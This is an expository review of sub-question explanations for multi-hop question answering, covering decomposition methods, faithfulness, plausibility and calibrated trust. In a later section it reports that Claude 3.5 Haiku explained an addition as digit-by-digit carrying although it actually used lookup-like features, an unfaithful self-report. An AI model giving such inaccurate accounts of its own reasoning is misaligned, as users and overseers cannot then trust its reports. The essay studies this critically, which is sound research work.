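# Sub-questions as explanations of question-answering systems, and what users learn from them

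## What a sub-question explanation is

A question-answering system is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, often after processing documents that come with the question. A multi-hop question requires the system to combine two or more separate facts. A sub-question explanation shows, next to the answer, simpler questions derived from the original (sub-questions) and the system's answers to them (sub-answers).

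*Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) gives the example question "Who is the mother of the Texas businessman that co-founded Ignite! Learning, Inc?" The accompanying passage mentions two co-founders of the company, the Texas businessman Neil Bush in 1999 and Ken Leonard a year later. It also names Neil Bush's parents, former President George H. W. Bush and Barbara Bush. One sub-question is which Texas businessman co-founded the company, and the sub-answer is Neil Bush. The other is "Who is Neil Bush's mother?", and the sub-answer is Barbara Bush, which also answers the original question.

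A decomposition is a set of sub-questions together with their order and dependencies. Order matters in the Ignite! Learning example because nobody can write the question about Neil Bush's mother until they know his name. *Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025), a study of where people struggle with such questions, separates the work into decomposing the question, retrieving the facts and integrating the sub-answers. Integration is trivial in the Ignite! Learning example because the last sub-answer is the final answer. It takes more work for a question such as whether the rock bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members, because the system must find two numbers and then compare them.

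Both questions come from HotpotQA, the dataset used in most experiments on sub-question explanations. To build it, Yang, Qi and colleagues (*HotpotQA*, 2018) showed paid crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that required both, which produced 112,779 usable examples. Bridge questions connect the paragraphs through a shared entity (Neil Bush, in the running example), while comparison questions compare two similar things. The workers also marked the sentences that determine each answer. In the "distractor" version of the test, a system receives the two relevant paragraphs mixed with eight others. In the "full wiki" version, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Yang and colleagues judged that about 6% of a sample of 100 questions needed only one paragraph, and that another 2% had no answer. The dataset is still in use, and *KGCaRe*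 (2026), a paper on question answering with knowledge graphs, reports tests on 500 HotpotQA questions.

### What a reader might notice

The table shows three possible displays for the Ignite! Learning question. The top row follows the example in Xie and colleagues, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Case | Which Texas businessman co-founded the company? | Who is Neil Bush's mother? | Final answer |
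|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | Neil Bush | Barbara Bush | Barbara Bush |
| One sub-answer wrong | Ken Leonard | Barbara Bush | Barbara Bush |
| Sub-answers right, final answer wrong | Neil Bush | Barbara Bush | Laura Bush |

When the steps and the answer are all correct, a reader who knows nothing about the Bush family sees two steps that lead to the answer and finds no reason to doubt it. Seeing that the steps fit together is weaker than checking the facts, since two wrong sub-answers could fit together just as well.

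When the sub-answer is "Ken Leonard", the final answer is correct but doesn't follow from the sub-answers, because the system has named one man and the next sub-question is about another. An attentive reader might conclude that the system got lucky, or that it reached Barbara Bush without identifying the businessman. The reader can see the mismatch only because both sub-questions were fixed in advance. If the system's own sub-answer had been inserted into the next sub-question, the reader would have seen "Who is Ken Leonard's mother?" instead. A system could even answer "Barbara Bush" to that question, because in the passage as Xie and colleagues print it, the sentence about her children begins with "He" and comes straight after Ken Leonard's name. The explanation would then look as orderly as the top row of the table, and only a reader with the passage at hand could spot the error.

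If the final answer is "Laura Bush" (Neil Bush's sister-in-law), the reader sees that the system has given two different names for the same woman, so at least one must be wrong. The display does not show which, but it gives the reader a reason to check the answer before relying on it.

Real systems produce all of these patterns. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, separately asked three systems the sub-questions for 1,000 HotpotQA questions that an annotator had verified. Under a scoring rule that accepts near matches, each system got the final answer and the second sub-answer right but the first sub-answer wrong on 16% to 17% of the questions. On about 4%, it got both sub-answers right but the final answer wrong. Their example of the more common pattern is a question about the year in which Guns N' Roses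 performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The system correctly answered 1999 but gave the film as *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

### Explaining one answer

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish global interpretability, which concerns general patterns, from local interpretability, which concerns the reasons for a specific decision. A notice that a system answers nine in ten HotpotQA questions correctly describes the system as a whole. The display with Neil Bush and Barbara Bush applies to only one answer, so it is a candidate for an explanation of an individual output, meaning an account of why the system gave this answer to this question.

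The two sub-answers give a good reason to think that Barbara Bush is the correct answer, but that doesn't mean they are the reason the system produced her name. Researchers call this second issue faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The Ignite! Learning display is faithful to the extent that the system actually arrived at Neil Bush and used that result to arrive at Barbara Bush.

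Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The same display is plausible because its steps are easy to follow and end at the answer, and it would be just as plausible if the system had merely picked out the only woman in the passage. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that an interpretation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since the judge would act on it.

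Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe the reasoning process directly and compare it with the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. It treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to a yes-or-no verdict, because any explanation simplifies and a critic can nearly always find an input on which it departs from what the model did. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks or inputs.

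Simulatability is how well people can predict a system's behaviour from the information shown to them. In the version that Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation, a person sees the input and the explanation and has to predict the model's output, regardless of the true answer. Someone who saw the sub-answers "Neil Bush" and "Barbara Bush" but not the final answer would presumably predict "Barbara Bush". That prediction would be wrong for the system that answered "Laura Bush", even though Barbara Bush is the correct answer. In their user experiments, Xie and colleagues instead asked participants to judge whether the system's answer was correct.

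Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with a system's reliability. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, and defined calibration as how closely a person's trust in the automation matches its capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. A reader who accepts "Barbara Bush" when everything fits but hesitates over the wrong answer, "Laura Bush", has calibrated trust in these two answers, while a reader who accepts both overtrusts the system on "Laura Bush".

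Lee and See also use the term resolution for how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a system is right nine times in ten and a user gives every answer 90% confidence. The user is well calibrated on average but cannot tell which answers are wrong. An explanation attached to each answer could in principle help the user identify them, but it could also just make every answer look better. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) excludes studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because researchers who have no information about the system's actual ability cannot tell whether a rise in trust was appropriate.

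### Beliefs about competence and beliefs about process

A user's mental model of a system is their set of beliefs about what it can do and how it works, which they use to predict its behaviour. It includes beliefs about competence and beliefs about process, and a sub-question explanation can affect them separately. Beliefs about competence concern whether an answer will be right, such as "this system seems to have the Bush family straight, so Barbara Bush is probably correct." Beliefs about process concern how the system reached the answer, such as "it found Neil Bush and then looked up his mother." Wischnewski and colleagues make a similar distinction in their list of factors behind trust in automation, where performance means the system's general reliability and process means how well people understand its inner workings.

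A person can correctly judge a system's answer and still misunderstand how the system reached it. Suppose a system answers correctly by returning the only woman mentioned in the passage. A reader who sees the answer presented with sub-questions will rightly believe it but wrongly think the system worked it out in two steps. Tang and colleagues suspect something similar in the Guns N' Roses case, where the model may have found "1999" by matching the band's name against nearby text, without identifying the film. Conversely, an engineer who built a system to answer in two steps knows its process well but may still overestimate how often it gets each step right.

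Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show that an explanation can be convincing and useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning. In it, an explanation method highlights input words as important to the model's decision, but it picks random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would find the content words more convincing and would do better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though every highlight would be a false claim about the model's reasoning. They conclude that better user performance shows only that the plausibility of the explanations correlates with the correctness of the model.

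The same argument applies to sub-answers, although the example is extreme and sub-answers from the system itself carry more information than random highlights. If people who see sub-answers become better at spotting wrong final answers, they have learned something about the system's competence. Their improvement isn't evidence that the system works through the displayed steps, and it doesn't show whether they believe that it does. A study would have to examine those beliefs separately.

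### From accuracy to explanation

Researchers first split questions to answer more of them correctly. In *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019) introduced DecompRC, which turns a multi-hop question into single-hop ones that an existing reading model can answer, then combines the results. They reported the best published results on HotpotQA at the time. They also offered the sub-questions as "explainable evidence" for the system's decisions, so explanation was an early by-product of the work on accuracy.

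*Text Modular Networks* (Khot, Khashabi and colleagues, 2020) made explanation a main aim. Its system, ModularQA, writes one sub-question at a time, sends it to either a reading model or a calculator, and takes the last sub-answer as the final answer. Khot and colleagues called the resulting sequence a faithful explanation of the model's reasoning. On DROP, a dataset that requires arithmetic over text, ModularQA's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 3.7 points below that of a leading system that offered no such explanation, a gap they considered modest. People who compared ModularQA's explanations with those of a decomposition model by Min and colleagues found ModularQA's more trustworthy, more understandable and preferable in 67% to 78% of cases. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, those ratings measure plausibility, so the claim of faithfulness has to rest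 on how the system is built and on tests of whether it behaves accordingly.

Sub-questions can also accompany an answer without being used to produce it. *Ask to Understand* (2022) describes a model with one module that answers the multi-hop question in the conventional way and another that writes sub-questions. The two modules share a text encoder and are trained together, and the paper presents the sub-questions as a further explanation of why the model predicts its answer. These sub-questions are less closely connected to the answer than those in ModularQA, where the last step produces the answer.

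Xie and colleagues left the question-answering system unchanged, took sub-questions from elsewhere, and asked the system each one separately from the original question, a procedure they call probing. They never trained the system on sub-questions because they wanted its sub-answers to reflect what it had learned from the main task alone. The system also answers the original question on its own, so the sub-answer "Neil Bush" plays no part in producing this direct answer, "Barbara Bush". They proposed showing users the sub-questions and sub-answers to help them judge when to trust an answer, and tested this on people.

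## How a question is split into sub-questions

Xie and colleagues used a decomposer, the model or procedure that splits up the original question, to get the sub-questions they put to their system. A bad decomposer can make a good system seem unreliable. For example, if the second Ignite! Learning sub-question read "Who is the mother?", the system might name any mother in the passage, and a reader would blame the system for a fault in the question.

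### What a good decomposition needs

Someone who has not seen the original question should be able to answer each sub-question, so a sub-question should be written as "Who is Neil Bush's mother?" rather than "Who is his mother?" Together, the sub-questions should also be enough to answer the original question, so a decomposition of the question about LostAlone and Guster has to include the comparison as well as the two numbers.

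The sub-questions must preserve the meaning of the original question. If a decomposer wrote "Who co-founded Ignite! Learning?" and left out "Texas businessman", both Neil Bush and Ken Leonard would be correct sub-answers, but only Neil Bush leads to Barbara Bush. When one sub-question depends on the answer to another, the decomposition should mark that dependency so that programs and readers can tell which to answer first.

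In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine sufficiency and meaning in one condition: a model that answers every sub-question correctly must reach the correct answer to the original question. The condition had to be strict because they compared models' direct answers with answers reached through sub-questions. If the decomposition were faulty, the two answers could differ even if the model knew all the facts.

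### Three early decomposers

DecompRC, the 2019 system by Min and colleagues, builds its sub-questions from words in the original question. A model picks out a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of words, and simple rules turn it into a question. For the Ignite! Learning question, the system could put "which" in front of "the Texas business man that co-founded Ignite! Learning, Inc". The rest of the question, with the first sub-answer inserted, becomes the second sub-question. Picking a span is easier to learn than writing a sentence, so Min and colleagues needed only 400 hand-labelled examples. The system tries several ways of splitting each question, answers all of them, and uses a scoring model to choose among the results. Because the words come from the original, little of the meaning is lost. However, the wording can be clumsy, and DecompRC cannot ask about anything the question doesn't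 mention.

In *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering*, Perez, Lewis and colleagues (2020) tried to do without labelled examples. They collected millions of questions from the internet and matched each multi-hop question with simple questions that resembled it, calling each match a pseudo-decomposition. The matches are rough, so the Ignite! Learning question might be matched with a question about a different Texas businessman. Their model, ONUS (One-to-N Unsupervised Sequence transduction), learned from these matches to write its own sub-questions. Matching by resemblance does little to teach the model to put the sub-questions in a useful order or to connect one with the next.

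For ModularQA, Khot and colleagues wanted sub-questions that existing reading models could already answer. They used a language model trained to write questions in the style of SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of single-hop reading questions, and gave it hints about what each sub-question should ask. A second model, trained on the same dataset, answered the sub-questions. Khot and colleagues sampled five chains of sub-questions for each original question, discarded the noisy ones, and used the rest to train the part of ModularQA that writes the next sub-question. The training data is therefore designed to contain sub-questions that one particular kind of model can answer.

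Xie and colleagues call the surviving chains "silver" decompositions, because they are of high quality but no person wrote them. Their main experiment used these decompositions, which were available for only 676 of the 7,405 questions in HotpotQA's validation set. These questions may split more cleanly than most, since the noisy chains had already been removed. Some chains also contained a third step, a mathematical operation, which Xie and colleagues removed because the systems they tested could not do this kind of arithmetic. For those questions, the two remaining sub-questions collect the inputs but leave out the step that combines them, so they are no longer sufficient to answer the original question.

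### The Pavillon du Butard question

Xie and colleagues show the sub-questions that each decomposer produced for one HotpotQA question. The question is what the French call the war in which the Prussians occupied the Pavillon du Butard, a former royal hunting lodge near Paris.

| Source | First sub-question | Second sub-question |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | During what war was Pavillon du Butard occupied by the Prussians? | What was the name that the French called the Franco-Prussian War? |
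| ModularQA | During what war was the Pavillon du Butard occupied? | What is the French name for the Franco-Prussian War? |
| ONUS | What is the name the french give to the war? | During which war did the prussians occupy the pavillon du butard? |
| DecompRC | which war during which the prussians occupied the pavillon … | what is the name the french give to Franco-Prussian War … |

The silver sub-questions meet all the requirements, apart from some awkward wording in the second. ModularQA's first sub-question leaves out the Prussians. This is harmless if only one army ever occupied the building, but if troops also occupied it in another war, the sub-question has two correct answers. ModularQA's second sub-question uses the phrase "the French name", so a system could translate "Franco-Prussian War" into French instead of giving the name French people actually use (often the War of 1870).

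ONUS has a more serious problem. Its first sub-question asks for the name of "the war" before anything has established which war, so nobody could answer it on its own. The wording doesn't link the two sub-questions either. They contain all the information from the original question, but the reader has to reverse their order and make the connection. A system with the relevant passages might still give the right name, especially if they discuss only one war, and the fault would then not show in the display.

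DecompRC gets the order right, keeps the mention of the Prussians, and names the war in its second sub-question. Its weakness is the ungrammatical phrase "which war during which". A reader can still interpret it, and a reading model probably can too.

In every source except ONUS, the second sub-question contains "Franco-Prussian War", the correct answer to the first. Because this name comes with the sub-question and not from the system under test, the second sub-question is meaningful even if the system answers the first one wrong. However, the pair does not test whether the system could have used its own answer to the first sub-question to answer the second.

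Xie and colleagues also asked 30 people to rank the four sources on 30 questions, this time with the system's sub-answers included. The silver decompositions came first in 50% of the rankings for how well-formed the questions and answers were, and DecompRC came last in 64%. DecompRC also came last most often for relatedness (50%) and informativeness (53%), with ONUS usually third. In the Pavillon du Butard example, however, ONUS has worse logic than DecompRC. People may dislike broken grammar more than a missing link between steps. Their preferences are also an imperfect guide to usefulness, since DecompRC's sub-questions helped people judge answers more than ONUS's did.

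### Writing dependencies down

Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, treated splitting a question as a task in its own right, separate from answering it. Their dataset, BREAK, contains more than 83,000 questions from existing datasets, each with a decomposition in a notation called QDMR (Question Decomposition Meaning Representation). A QDMR decomposition is an ordered list of short instructions in ordinary English, in which a number refers back to the result of an earlier step. For the Pavillon du Butard question, it might look like this:

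1. return the war in which the Prussians occupied the Pavillon du Butard
2. return the name that the French give to #1

The "#1" shows that a sub-question depends on the answer to the first one without revealing that answer. The notation can also express the step that combines two results. For the question about LostAlone and Guster, the first two sub-questions would ask how many members each band has, and adding "return if #1 is the same as #2" would make the set sufficient to answer the original question.

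Readers can't easily follow a sub-question that contains "#1", so the user interface has to replace it with an answer. The designer must choose between the system's own answer and the correct one. If the interface uses the system's answer, a mistake at the first step changes the second question, as with "Who is Ken Leonard's mother?" Using the correct answer requires someone to know it beforehand, which is possible in an experiment but not when a user asks a new question.

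Madhwal and colleagues use a newer notation that resembles computer code. Each line has a name, a question, placeholders for earlier answers and the type of answer it should return, such as a list or a single piece of text. Their example is the question "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital?" The steps are to list the founding members, find their capitals and pick the northernmost one. The answer to the original question is a country, but a program that followed these steps literally would return a city. The example therefore fails their own condition that correct sub-answers must lead to the correct final answer. Most readers would supply the country without noticing the missing step, which suggests that people checking decompositions by eye could easily miss such errors.

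### Prompting a language model

Researchers no longer need to train a special model to split questions, because a general-purpose language model can do it. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ammann, Golde and Akbik, 2025) describes a system that does this with one fixed prompt and no further training, then searches for documents with each sub-question separately. If the question is whether Mars or Venus has more moons, the model can write a sub-question about each planet's moons. The system also searches with the original question, so a poor decomposition cannot remove documents that an ordinary search would have found.

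This works well when the sub-questions are independent, as with the two planets. A bridge question is harder because the model writes all the sub-questions before the system looks anything up, so it has to recall or guess Neil Bush's name. A system can avoid this by leaving a placeholder for the name, as Madhwal and colleagues do, or by writing each sub-question only after answering the previous one, as ModularQA does.

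Researchers now also use prompting to produce reference decompositions. When a dataset already had step-by-step annotations, Madhwal and colleagues had a language model translate them into their notation. For the other datasets, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the steps from the question alone. They then checked every decomposition by hand to make sure that any wrong answers came from the models they were testing.

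### How good machine-made decompositions are

In a separate test, Madhwal and colleagues checked whether a model could write usable decompositions without this human correction. They inspected 120 decompositions written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, with 20 from each of six datasets. They accepted a decomposition as valid if it was consistent with the original question and kept the intended multi-hop structure. Of the 120, 103 (85.8%) were valid. If users asked questions like those in the sample, about one in seven of the explanations they saw would be based on a faulty decomposition.

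Madhwal and colleagues also had a language model compare the decompositions with the hand-checked references, step by step. About 84% of the generated steps matched a reference step, and the generated steps covered about 87% of the reference steps. The decompositions contained roughly 8% more steps than the references. Madhwal and colleagues put more weight on the inspection by hand, because an automatic comparison can penalise a decomposition that is different but equally valid. They add that weaker models often struggle to write good decompositions.

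Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, report higher figures for two newer models. Their method has a language model search the web for several candidate answers, then checks each one against a set of sub-questions. They examined 30 decompositions from each model and judged all 30 from GPT-5-mini and 29 from Gemini 3 Flash to be faithful. "Faithful" here means that the sub-questions preserve what the original question requires, not that they reflect how the system reached its answer.

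The one failure involved a question about an author who was "nominated twice for a writing award in the 1990s". Gemini 3 Flash turned this into two checks, one for a nomination for a writing award and one for a second writing award. An author nominated twice for the same award fits the question but could fail the second check. All the other requirements in that decomposition were correct, so a reader would have had to compare it closely with the question to find the mistake.

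The gap between 86% and nearly 100% is not a reliable measure of progress, because the two teams used different questions and standards, and each judged decompositions that mattered for its own method. Thirty successes out of thirty are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. More importantly, Zhao and colleagues studied an easier kind of decomposition. Their sub-questions check an answer that the system already has, rather than help it find one. For the Ignite! Learning question, the checks might be that the candidate is the mother of a certain man, that he is a Texas businessman and that he co-founded the company. Almost every phrase in the question can become a check, and the order of the checks matters much less. Readers shown these checks would learn why Barbara Bush fits the question, but not how the system found her.

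### Questions that fit the method badly

Some multi-hop questions can be answered without being decomposed, even when a good decomposition exists. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) made this point about HotpotQA in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. Their model considers each paragraph separately, so it cannot combine facts from two of them, but it still reached an F1 score of 67, comparable to the best multi-hop systems of the time. People who did not see all the supposedly necessary paragraphs could answer more than 80% of the questions.

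Such shortcuts often exist because the question asks for a specific type of thing. If it asks for a year and the relevant paragraph mentions only one year, the reader can skip the first hop, just as a system could pick the only woman in the Ignite! Learning passage. Yang and colleagues' estimate of single-paragraph questions was much lower because they tested whether one paragraph was enough to establish the answer, and a system can often guess correctly from a paragraph that doesn't establish it.

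Xie and colleagues accept that multi-hop questions do not always require multi-hop reasoning, and deliberately chose systems with no components designed specifically for it. They also gave these systems only the two relevant paragraphs, without the eight distractors, which probably made shortcuts even easier. The sub-questions can still be a correct decomposition of the question, but these facts make it riskier to assume that the system went through them.

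Other questions do not mention the steps needed to answer them. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset of such questions. To answer the one in the title, a person might ask when Aristotle lived, when the laptop was invented, and whether the first date came before the second. None of these sub-questions appears in the original, so a decomposer like DecompRC cannot extract them. A language model can generate them from general knowledge, but it could equally use another strategy, such as asking whether ancient Greece had electricity. Readers therefore have to judge whether the strategy makes sense, because they cannot check these sub-questions against the question's wording as they can in the Pavillon du Butard example.

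Ambiguous questions and questions whose answers change over time also cause problems. Madhwal and colleagues removed both kinds, along with questions whose decomposition was malformed or did not lead to the answer. Of the six datasets, HotpotQA lost the largest share of questions, 26 of the 300 sampled. The loss is small, but their results describe only questions that people had already found clear enough to split.

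Questions that call for an overall judgement are less suited to being split. The question of whether a translation of a poem is any good could be split into questions about accuracy, rhythm and tone. But a translation might do well on all three and still read badly, and two critics who agreed on every sub-answer might weigh them differently. Correct sub-answers would then not be enough to determine the final answer, however carefully the decomposer works. Zhao and colleagues face a milder version of this problem because they give every check equal weight, and they acknowledge that some may matter more than others. They mainly tested questions with a single short answer, and they expect that long reports or structured tables may need a different approach.

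### How finely to split

Even a question that splits cleanly can have several good decompositions. The first Ignite! Learning sub-question combines two conditions, and a finer split would ask who co-founded the company and then which co-founder was a Texas businessman. If the system named Ken Leonard, the finer split would show whether it had failed to find Neil Bush or had found both men and picked the wrong one. However, the reader would have an extra step to read for every answer, including the correct ones. Splitting too far can also distort a question's meaning, as it did in the question about the author who was nominated twice.

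Language models do not reliably judge how finely to split a question. Ammann and colleagues let their model write up to five sub-questions per question, and it wrote exactly five for 98.6% of HotpotQA questions, although 67.4% of the dataset's questions have only two supporting facts. The number of sub-questions had almost no correlation with the number of facts needed, so the model seems to have treated the prompt's limit as a target. This matters little for search, where extra sub-questions bring in extra documents and a later step filters out the irrelevant ones. But in an explanation, readers would have to work out which two or three of the five sub-questions matter.

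The models in Zhao and colleagues' work adapted the number of checks more to the question. They wrote about 13 checks per question in BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of web searches with many conditions, and between three and four on the other three benchmarks. Each extra check added work, because the system had to look for evidence on it.

Splitting a question more finely can make automated scores more precise. *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that judges whether a generated image matches its text description. The model turns the description into yes-or-no sub-questions and scores the image by the share it satisfies. With four sub-questions, an image can receive five different scores, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict gives the same result to an image with one small mistake and one that gets everything wrong. Liu and colleagues used these scores to train image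 generators. On GenEval, which tests features such as the number, colour and position of objects, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.77 after training with graded scores and 0.68 with pass-or-fail verdicts.

They also prove that graded scores always rank images of different quality correctly. But the proof assumes that a description splits into sub-questions without any loss, and it defines an image's quality as the number of sub-questions it satisfies, so the conclusion is nearly true by definition. The training results are better evidence, though they concern a program that can process a long list of sub-questions without skipping any. A person who reads 13 sub-answers instead of two has more chances to spot a mistake, but may also skim them. Xie and colleagues always showed two, so their experiments could not measure that trade-off.

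## When sub-answers count as an explanation of the answer

A reader who sees "Neil Bush" and "Barbara Bush" beside the final answer can't tell whether the system had those sub-answers before it gave the final one. The same display can come from three different arrangements, and what the reader may conclude about why the system answered "Barbara Bush" depends on which one produced it.

### Three ways to produce the same display

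Xie and colleagues used decompositional probes, which are sub-questions asked separately. They ran their system three times for each HotpotQA question, once on the original and once on each of the two sub-questions. They supplied the same paragraphs each time, and no run received the output of another.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., Anthropic, 2023) compares two arrangements in which the sub-answers come before the final answer. Both build on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model receives the original question, then writes and answers sub-questions one at a time until it signals that it has finished. The model is then prompted to give the most likely answer based on everything above. Because this all happens in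 one continuous text, the model can see the original question while it answers each sub-question.

In factored decomposition, the model answers each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the original question or the other sub-questions. The model first breaks the original question into sub-questions, some of which may refer to answers it doesn't have yet. It answers the ones that don't depend on others, then uses those sub-answers to revise the list. For example, it might change "Who is the mother of the man in question 1?" to "Who is Neil Bush's mother?" When it signals that it has enough information, it receives the original question again with all the sub-questions and sub-answers, and gives the final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call this last stage recomposition.

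| Arrangement | What a reader may conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Decompositional probe | Given this passage, the system names Neil Bush as the businessman and Barbara Bush as his mother. | Whether it identified Neil Bush on the way to its direct answer |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | The model had written both sub-answers before it gave the final answer. | Whether it was already leaning towards Barbara Bush and chose sub-answers to fit |
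| Factored decomposition | The model produced each sub-answer without seeing the original question, and the final step received both. | Whether the final step relied on them |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues give an example in which two of these arrangements produce the same text. The question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. With both chain-of-thought decomposition and factored decomposition, the model generates sub-questions about when each band formed, answers them with 1996 and 2004, and gives yes as the final answer. A user interface would have to show which arrangement the model used, because nobody could tell from the sub-answers.

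### Two systems with identical answers

Two systems could give identical answers to every question and sub-question, and so produce identical displays, while reaching the original answer differently. One composes facts by finding Neil Bush in the passage and then finding his mother. The other recalls "Barbara Bush" directly because the Ignite! Learning question was in its training data. It can also answer both sub-questions, but it doesn't use those answers when it receives the original question. The statement "it found Neil Bush and then looked up his mother" is therefore true only of the first system.

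To tell the two systems apart, someone could edit the passage so that Neil Bush had a different mother, then ask the original question again. The composing system would give the new name, while the recalling system might still answer "Barbara Bush". Asking more sub-questions about the original passage would not help, because the systems agree on those as well. If they also agreed on every edited passage, the only remaining option would be to examine their internal computations.

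Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption would block the argument, because two systems that agreed on every possible input would have to reason in the same way, and a method that explained them differently would be unfaithful. They set out the assumption so that others can debate it, and leave its validity to later work. It is hard to accept in general, because one person may multiply 12 by 12 while another remembers that the answer is 144, and they will always give the same answer.

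Real models also use methods that their explanations omit. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an analysis of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got 95, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, which gives the same answer, but didn't mention the lookup.

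Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can follow several routes to the same answer at once, and that one route can take over when another is blocked. Much of this evidence comes from smaller models and may not apply fully to larger ones. If it does apply, a system might both compose the answer and recall it when it answers the Ignite! Learning question, in which case the two-step account would be incomplete.

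Finding information in a model's internal state does not show that the model used it. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a cat as a carnivore. A researcher may find information about whiskers in the classifier's internal state, but the classifier may not have used it to reach its decision. Some later methods therefore remove the information and check whether the decision changes. Decompositional probes have the same problem, since a system that can name Neil Bush when asked may not have used his name to answer the original question.

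### Explaining what the system can do

Xie and colleagues want explanations to serve a different purpose, which is to help users build a mental model of when to trust an answer. In their view, a system that generates an explanation alongside its answer learns to justify the answer, whereas probes provide evidence of what the system can do. The two-systems argument does little to weaken this position, because the composing and recalling systems are equally reliable on the Ignite! Learning question. Users who see the same display from both systems and trust them equally have made no mistake.

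Sub-answers are reasonable evidence of competence because they come from the same system working on the same passage. If the system names the wrong businessman, it has made a mistake on a closely related question. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, people also judged answers somewhat more accurately when they could see the sub-answers.

However, evidence that a system is competent doesn't necessarily explain its answers. A note that the system is usually right about American political families could also help users decide whether to accept "Barbara Bush", but it wouldn't explain why the system gave that answer.

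Xie and colleagues go further and define the quality of an explanation partly as fidelity to the underlying model, and they measure it with a simulatability experiment. But their participants judged whether the answer was correct, which people can do well without knowing how the system works.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates forward simulation, in which researchers withhold the system's decision, from studies of human-AI decision-making. In those studies, people see the decision and the explanation, and researchers measure how much they rely on it or how well the person and the AI perform together. Xie and colleagues' participants did best when they could see both the answer and the sub-answers, a condition that more closely resembles the decision-making studies. The 2026 paper also notes that even successful forward simulation demonstrates only one of several abilities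 that make up understanding.

Withholding the final answer alone would not have made the Ignite! Learning display a good test, because the last sub-answer reveals it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoid this problem by testing people on examples they have not seen explained. They also ask people to predict what a model will do with an edited input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had earlier proposed a related task, counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees the input, output and explanation and says what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

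A user who thinks the system works in two steps should predict a new answer when the passage is changed to give Neil Bush a different mother. If the system still answers "Barbara Bush", the user was wrong about the process, even if they correctly judged its competence on the original passage. So the argument from competence is a good reason to show people the probes, but it doesn't show that the probes explain the individual answer.

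### The functional view

On the functional view, an explanation is good if it serves the recipient's purpose. Barez and colleagues describe a simple version of this view, which they think has serious limits. In their example, a model reaches a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data but explains it with textbook medical knowledge. The doctor can verify the diagnosis by checking the textbook reasoning. The explanation is useful, but it is a justification of the diagnosis, not an account of how the model produced it. A doctor who confuses the two may trust the model too much and miss errors caused by the copying.

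Jacovi and colleagues defend a more demanding version and apply it specifically to explanations of process. They hold that an explanation succeeds if it gives the person a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of the system do not contradict. They don't require the explanation to be correct, because people accept explanations from one another without any guarantee of correctness, and because a completely faithful explanation of an AI system that humans could read is probably unattainable. Faithfulness still helps, since it makes contradictions less likely.

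An explanation can still succeed after a contradiction, because the person can revise their mental model and test it again. Jacovi and colleagues therefore think that explanation should ideally be interactive. They do not specify how long someone must search for contradictions before accepting an explanation, and suggest that society or regulators should decide.

This version can handle the recalling system. A user who thinks the system works in two steps will expect its answer to change when the passage does, and testing it on a single edited passage could prove them wrong. If no test contradicted the user's belief, a defender of the functional view could argue that the remaining difference between the systems has no consequences for users. That position is much stronger than accepting any explanation people find helpful.

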